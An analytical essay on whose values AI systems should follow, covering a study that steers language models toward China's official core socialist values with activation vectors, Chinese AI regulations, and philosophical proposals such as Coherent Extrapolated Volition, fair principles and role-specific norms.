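|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
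| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

Before steering, the ratings of the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, varied by less than 5 points across these languages, while Mistral's varied by 28 points. Llama's support was also notably weak in Arabic. In English, Llama, an American model trained mainly on English text, supported the values about as strongly as Qwen2.5 did. Either these values are widely shared, at least when the alternative is selfish or corrupt, or the models have learned to approve of almost anything that sounds responsible.

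The ratings probably overstate how strongly the models favour the values, because the model rated each action separately. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between the two actions, it picked the value-upholding one only about 62 per cent of the time, and this figure varied by 1 percentage point across the four languages. (These figures are labelled as ratings in the table, but they match the choice rates in the text.) The value-upholding action was always option A, so a bias towards either letter would have affected the result.

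To steer a model, the team recorded its internal activations as it processed each kind of action. At each layer of the network they subtracted the average for conflicting actions, μ⁻, from the average for value-upholding ones, μ⁺, and scaled the difference to length 1. They then added a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations h while the model was answering:

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

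h′ = h + αv

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for value-upholding actions and (0, −3) for conflicting ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 1, the setting the team used, steering changes activations of (1, 2) to (1.6, 2.8). Each of the twelve values has its own vectors, and steering doesn't change the model's weights.

The team steered only the half of the layers where the two averages were furthest apart, because steering every layer lowered the ratings. Within that half, they steered a layer only if its activations already pointed at least slightly in the direction of v. This should protect unrelated conversations, but the method, as described, then strengthens a leaning the model already has and does nothing when the activations point the opposite way. On three groups of MMLU questions, steering lowered Qwen3-8B's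 scores by less than half a point.

Average ratings rose in all 16 combinations of model and language, and Mistral's spread between languages shrank from 28 points to 10. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the same table lists a rival method as raising Llama's Russian rating by 24.7 points from 81.7, to 106.4, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100.

The effect also varied widely between values. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between actions in Japanese, steering raised its support for the rule of law from 64 to 94 per cent. In Chinese, its support for freedom, the value it supported least, was 55 per cent after steering. A government using this method would instil only some of its twelve values in the model.

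Vectors computed from the Chinese dilemmas also raised ratings in five other languages. Xu and colleagues conclude that models partly share their representations of values across languages. This would explain how a model can answer differently in Chinese and Russian but respond to the same vectors in both. But most of the conflicting actions are selfish or corrupt, so the vectors may represent a general difference between decent and indecent conduct more than anything specifically Chinese.

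The change in free-form answers fits this interpretation. When a user asked how young women working in prostitution evade inspections, Qwen2.5-32B mentioned coded language and bribery before steering. After steering, it refused, appealed to a harmonious and stable social order, and suggested reporting crimes to the police. Developers in many countries would want the refusal, but the appeal to social order sounds more like the official list. The team could separate general moral influences from specifically Chinese ones by computing another vector from dilemmas about ordinary honesty and selfishness, with no Chinese setting. If that vector raised support for the twelve values just as much, the Chinese content would explain little of the increase.

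### What Chinese law requires

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the core socialist values. Seven government departments issued the measures, which took effect in August 2023 and are available in English in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. An earlier draft said that AI-generated content should embody these values, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023).

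Neither version explains how a chatbot should promote friendliness or dedication. In the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, the clause on the values immediately forbids content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information.

A national standard in force since November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns these prohibitions into a test. It lists eight kinds of content that violate the core socialist values, closely following Article 4. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output must be free of these and 23 other risks, including discrimination and breaches of privacy. Developers need at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each of the eight kinds, covering every language the service supports. The standard also calls for at least 500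 questions that a model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard questions whether its stricter requirements can be enforced, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

The law and the study use the same list differently. The standard mostly tests whether a model avoids prohibited content, while C-Voices tests whether it acts on the values when doing so means giving something up. A model could pass the official test and still choose personal gain over dedication in every dilemma, or score perfectly on C-Voices and fail the official test by describing a political event in a way that harms the national image.

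Later rules ban output that violates the core socialist values and also require training data to conform to them. Five departments led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) issued these interim measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality and form a continuing emotional relationship with the user, such as AI companions, but exempt ordinary customer-service, question-answering and office tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. A provider that refuses to correct a violation may have to suspend the service and pay a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if it has harmed someone's life or health.

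### Official, reported and written values

"Chinese values" may mean the official list, the values residents report in surveys, or the values expressed in Chinese-language text. Xu and colleagues measure support for the official list, as interpreted through newspaper topics, a language model and two graduate students. They didn't ask a sample of Chinese residents what they would do in the dilemmas.

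The values a model would learn from Chinese text, from interviews with residents and from the official list can differ greatly. Duty to one's parents, for example, is central to Confucian writing, so a model could easily learn it from Chinese text, and many residents might mention it in an interview, but it is not among the twelve official values. If a woman in Chengdu asks whether to take a job abroad while her parents are ageing, the official values include dedication, which may favour the job, and patriotism, which may count against leaving. A model that had learned only those values might overlook her duty to her parents, which may matter most to her.

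Chinese-language text includes classical literature and the writing of people in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, as well as text from mainland China. If this text had taught models the official values, we would expect them to support those values most strongly in Chinese. None of the four models in the table did, and Qwen3-8B and Mistral gave their lowest ratings in Chinese. Poor ability in Chinese may explain Mistral's result, since weak language ability often causes large differences between languages, but it is very unlikely to explain Qwen3's. So when researchers find differences between a model's English and Chinese results on psychological scales, those differences don't show that the model has adopted the official values in either language.

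Testing people on C-Voices would be a useful next step. If mainland residents usually chose the value-upholding actions and people elsewhere didn't, the dataset would capture something distinctive about China. If respondents in Brazil and Germany chose those actions just as often, a high score would show only that the model shares some common values.

### Whether a country may decide

Even if residents' values differ from the official list, one can argue that a political community has the right to decide the values of systems used within it. Countries already set school curricula and broadcasting rules, and millions of people may now ask a chatbot about marriage, religion or politics. If the country doesn't choose how the chatbot answers by default, a company will, often a foreign one whose models may lean towards secular and self-expression values that most residents don't hold. The scope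 of China's rules fits this argument, since they apply to services offered to the public on the mainland and exempt research that the public can't use.

A government could leave the choice to each user instead. Xin (2026) compares rules on AI companions in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and attributes this approach to the United States. In Xin's account, American laws treat the technology as neutral and let users decide what kind of relationship to have with it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators assume that users are vulnerable and want developers to build social values into the product. The American approach gives individuals more control, but a user who never changes the settings still gets the values the company chose.

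The argument from self-determination seems right about foreign companies, but it is much less clear that it justifies this list. The argument rests on a community's right to decide, and the Party adopted the list without a competitive vote in which residents could have rejected it. A survey showing strong support would help the government's case, but it wouldn't show that residents had a say in the decision.

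Even a fair national vote could ignore minorities. A Tibetan Buddhist or a Uyghur Muslim may want religious advice from an AI companion, but the 2026 measures forbid content that carries out illegal religious activities, and the state decides which activities are legal. The 2023 measures require developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity and faith, which may protect believers from insulting answers but gives them no influence over the values the model applies.

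The case of dissenters is more damaging because it relies on the argument's own premise. A community that has the right to choose its values must also be able to change them, so its members need to hear and make the case against the current ones. If officials interpret incitement to overthrow the socialist system broadly, a chatbot may be unable to help somebody criticise one-party rule. That would make it harder for the community to change its values. A list adopted by referendum would face the same objection if it came with a ban on helping people argue for another list.

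Chinese speakers elsewhere took no part in the decision. The standard treats Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as outside its domestic territory, but a model that adopted the official values whenever someone wrote in Chinese would apply them in Taipei and Singapore too. As with medical guidelines, it would make more sense to go by the user's location than by their language.

A company can fairly easily limit steering to users on the mainland by adding the vectors only for them. Values that a model learns in training are harder to confine. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, and anyone abroad who downloads one gets whatever values it learned from its training data.

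## Proposals that do not add up present preferences

Any method that copies what people want today can also copy their mistakes. An accurate survey of American voters in 1800 would have given an AI system many views that most Americans now find appalling. Two proposals try to avoid this. One uses the wishes people would have after much reflection, and the other replaces preferences with norms that people could agree on for each kind of AI system.

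### What people would want on reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligence, an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He introduces the idea behind the proposal with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but goes against his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

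To extrapolate people's volitions on harder questions, the AI would model each person's mind and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wish to be, and had grown up further alongside others. It would rely less on a prediction if the result could easily have been different, if the person's wishes contradicted one another, or if their present self would struggle to understand the result.

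The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, which Yudkowsky calls coherence. A strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

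Coherence still requires comparing people's utilities. If a group's influence is its size multiplied by the strength of its wish, the 10 per cent must care six times as much as the 60 per cent to cancel them out, and Yudkowsky gives no rule for measuring this. He meant the process only as a first step, which could replace itself with whatever humanity would prefer, and within two days he doubted that his rules about influence belonged in it. But the first step still has to weigh people's wishes somehow before it can choose its replacement.

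Yudkowsky gave no group a larger say, not even the programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks". He asked what advice we would give to members of al-Qaeda who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. We would object to their building in their own values, as they would if an American atheist built in his. Each side could advise the other to include everybody and to extrapolate far enough to correct its own errors, and could follow that advice itself. Favouring nobody also gives people less reason to fight over who builds the system. Yudkowsky disliked giving wise and kind people more weight, because programmers who defined wisdom would in effect be choosing whose values prevailed. He also refused to build in a list of rights, and guessed that he would get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten.

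This is a good argument against naming a favoured group, but it doesn't settle which rule to use instead. Giving every nation equal weight favours neither al-Qaeda nor the atheist by name, but could produce a very different result from giving every person equal weight.

### Order, convergence and the living

The results of extrapolation may depend on the order of the steps, because each step changes the person who takes the next. Suppose a young man wishes he were more obedient to his elders, and doesn't know that they have lied to him about the outside world. If he learns the facts first, he may no longer want to obey, but if he becomes more obedient first, he may accept the elders' explanation of the facts. Yudkowsky recognised this problem and expected that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each satisfactory by its own standard. He was content with any endpoint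 that was a good place to live. The programmers would then influence which endpoint humanity reached, even if they tried hard not to.

People from different cultures may also still disagree after reflection, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the main problems with the proposal. Yudkowsky was more hopeful because many disagreements rest on factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also suggested that hatreds between groups cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He thought the attempt should fail visibly and safely if humanity turned out not to want anything coherent, because programmers must not force an agreement that doesn't exist.

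Some disputes would probably remain however much people knew. Believers and rock fans could agree on every fact about a festival on a fast day and still disagree about whether to hold it. Extrapolated wishes seem more likely to converge on preventing a deadly epidemic than on whether a poor district's clinic matters more than a university in the capital. Yudkowsky suggested that the process might provide only emergency help and leave people to decide the rest. Where wishes did converge, the agreement might partly reflect the relative sizes of the cultures. If the AI simulates cultures growing up together, a small one may adopt the views of a large one, as often happens in real life.

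The process would also start with only the people alive at the time. Their extrapolated wishes would decide whether to admit chimpanzees, and chimpanzees would have no say. Yudkowsky conceded that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

### Fair principles amid disagreement

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing about how to live, whereas Yudkowsky hoped that reflection would reduce disagreement. Even someone who had discovered the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone by evidence and argument, so building that morality into powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel proposes looking instead for principles that people could accept as fair while keeping their different beliefs.

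One proposal is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Some people favour human rights because they regard life as sacred, and others because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state. But rights against violence, which have wide support, don't determine which goals an AI system should pursue. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. People can also agree on words but disagree about what they mean. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including justice and privacy, but substantial differences over how to interpret and apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America.

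A second route is Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks people who didn't know their place in society or their moral beliefs would probably insist on safety, and might also require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. The third is democratic discussion and voting, which can give principles legitimacy because people have actually endorsed them.

Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. The fairness of agreed principles depends heavily on who takes part in choosing them. For example, a consensus among the free citizens of a slave society might well have included slavery. Gabriel's approach avoids this result because it treats everyone as free and equal, so the enslaved would have to take part too.

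More recent work applies similar standards to current methods. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that telling a system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance across the many settings where people use AI. Schuster and Kilov conclude in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that none of three methods (crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions) makes a controversial answer politically legitimate or gives enough reason to think it is right.

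### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, often on the spot. Someone choosing between careers in music and medicine may care about both creativity and helping others without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other. A utility function would rank the two careers even if that person has no ranking. Preferences also change with time, company and circumstance, so a system that tries to satisfy them has to choose which version to satisfy.

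Adding up preferences also requires comparing them between people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy. For example, one person's wish to avoid a severe illness should count for more than another's wish to avoid wearing a mask. But they deny that utility theory alone justifies such judgements. They also doubt that a central system could do the calculation, because it would have to infer everyone's preferences and coordinate production around the world to satisfy them.

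Their political objection is that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI has an incentive to do so. Even developers with a charitable mission have to raise money and obey the laws of their own countries. Any system that planned for all of humanity would also concentrate enormous power, and might well enforce its creators' values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead give each system norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should admit when it doesn't know what someone wants, help them think through hard choices without deciding for them, and refuse to harm others. Much current training already resembles this, because annotators often judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it. Their answers are then evidence about a standard, which the people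 affected by the system should negotiate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Developers ask users whether they would enjoy this, and most say yes. Suppose 95 users each gain 1 unit of utility and five authors each lose 10. The total is 95 − 50 = 45, so adding up utilities favours copying. But the survey asked about enjoyment, and the same users might say that copying the stories would be wrong.

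Under the alternative, the developers would first specify the role, such as a writing assistant open to the public, and then ask what users, authors and publishers could each reasonably reject. Authors could object that the system takes their work without permission, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto. The resulting norm might allow the assistant to write original stories in any genre but not to reproduce a copyrighted story without the copyright holder's permission. One justification is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that principles should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Another is that everyone might prefer the veto once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

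The example also shows what an agreement leaves open. Readers who can't afford books might reject the veto, and somebody has to decide whether they take part and whether their objection is reasonable. The Nash product, a common mathematical model of agreement, doesn't avoid these choices. In the version that Moore and colleagues tested, each group's utility is raised to the power of its weight before the results are multiplied:

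score = (readers' gain)ʷ × (authors' gain)¹⁻ʷ

Here w is the readers' weight, and we measure gains from what each side would have without an agreement.

| | Readers' gain | Authors' gain | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying | 9 | 1 | 3 | **7.2** |
| Paid licence | 4 | 4 | **4** | 4 |

The licence wins if the two groups have equal weight, and free copying wins if readers get more than about 63 per cent of the weight. The result also depends on the fallback, meaning what each group gets if there is no agreement. If authors could gain 2 by selling their stories elsewhere, free copying would leave them worse off than the fallback, and they would refuse it. Copyright law largely determines that fallback, so the people who wrote the law have already influenced the bargain.

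AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that randomness has a moral role in automated decisions. If only one of two applicants can have a flat and one has twice as strong a claim, a lottery could give her a two-thirds chance. But judging her claim to be twice as strong is another comparison between people that needs a justification.

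Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people can agree on norms much more easily than on a single scale for everybody's preferences. This seems right, since we can agree to stop at red lights without agreeing on how much anyone's time is worth. Where people can't agree and a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own system. Developers could also follow norms that people would hypothetically accept, although predicting those norms brings back some of the difficulties of extrapolation.

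The political objection also applies to their proposal, since a company may ignore an agreement that costs it money. They reply that norms demand less benevolence, because everyone benefits from cooperation and institutions can penalize withdrawal. This reply works best for people with bargaining power. Writers can sue, but a farmer whose bank uses a model to refuse him a loan may have nothing to bargain with.

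### Who should count

A person might count because they use a system, because it affects them, because they are a citizen of the country that regulates it, or because they are human. Considering someone's interests is different from giving them a say. A two-year-old can't vote on what a medical chatbot should advise about fevers, but her interests matter as much as her parents' do.

| | Using the system | Being affected | Citizenship | Being human |
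|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Only if they use it | Yes | Yes, but usually without a vote | Yes |
| People without internet access | Usually not | Yes, if its decisions reach them | Yes, in their own country | Yes |
| Future people | No | Yes, but nobody can ask them | Not yet | Yes, unless only the living count |
| Animals | No | Yes, if their suffering counts | No | No |

Counting only users' values is sensible for choices that concern only the user, such as how formal an assistant's replies should be. It would leave out the farmer if he has no internet access and never deals with the bank's model directly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that a system should respond to the needs of society as well as those of its users, and that developers might learn those needs from representative samples or from the communities most affected.

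If inclusion depends on being affected, the farmer is included, and so are the hens on a farm that an AI system manages. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators whom a potential harm would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about it. But we often can't tell whom a system will affect until we have decided what it will do. A widely used chatbot also affects almost everyone a little, so its developers would still have to decide how much each effect matters.

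Citizenship has the practical advantage that countries already have elections and courts, which people without internet access can use. It fits the argument for national self-determination, but it excludes a refugee whose asylum claim a model assesses. Gabriel gives two further reasons for not stopping at national principles: a society may widely support a practice that oppresses some of its members, and developers may be unable to divide a global technology neatly along national borders.

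Of the four grounds for inclusion, being human covers the most people, but it raises problems about those who can't speak for themselves. Yudkowsky doubted that we could extrapolate an infant's volition separately, because nothing in a six-month-old's mind may point towards becoming an ordinary adult. He would let humanity's combined volition protect infants. Gabriel notes that living people's preferences give future people some protection, since many of us care about our grandchildren, but that this concern weakens for more distant generations. He thinks it better to count future people in their own right.

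Future people and animals can't negotiate, so any agreement that includes them needs someone to act on their behalf. A trustee for people born in 2150 could ask what they would reasonably reject. That question makes little sense for a hen, so her trustee would have to rely on evidence about her welfare. The best basis for deciding whose interests matter seems to be whether the agreement affects them. The ability to take part is a reason to give someone a vote, but lacking it doesn't justify ignoring their interests.

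### Deprivation and the wish to harm

Including someone doesn't settle which of their preferences should count. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation and ask for less. Suppose a woman who has never seen a doctor says that a clinic would improve her life by 2 points out of 10, while a man used to private medicine says 8. Adding up their answers would favour building the clinic near him. Counting her as an affected person, a citizen or a human being doesn't change that if we use only her answer of 2, and if we count only users, we may never ask her.

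Extrapolation might correct her answer, since she might want much more after a year of good medical care. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences adapted to hardship needn't rest on ignorance, so information alone may not change them. Gabriel considers using people's interests instead, such as health, shelter and education, because most people accept that these are part of a good life. This risks letting somebody with power decide what is good for her. Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too quick to interfere when they think it is for someone else's good. A clinic is easier to justify than an attempt to change her religion, because she can choose not to visit the clinic.

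Some preferences are about other people's lives. Gabriel's examples include beliefs about other people's sexuality and the wish to see others fail painfully. Full information needn't remove these preferences, because a well-informed person can still be cruel. If only users count and Fred asks an assistant to help him hurt Steve, nobody represents Steve. Counting everyone affected gives Steve a claim against Fred. Counting all citizens or all humans usually includes both men, but Steve may still lose if most people share Fred's hatred.

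Yudkowsky hoped that reflection would deal with such cases. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by that wish once his hatred faded, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Yet Yudkowsky accepted as "a real possibility" that 80 per cent of humanity might coherently choose to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. As a safeguard, he considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and stop the process, but not change the outcome.

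Gabriel is more willing to set limits in advance, as are Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, and the assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe might try to dissuade Fred or refuse to help him. Such limits would protect Steve more reliably than hoping Fred would improve on reflection, but they require agreement on what counts as harm. In a town where most people think a gay couple's private life harms the community, the majority's definition would not protect the couple. That is a good reason to give more say over a rule to the people whose lives it would restrict than to people who merely disapprove of how they live.
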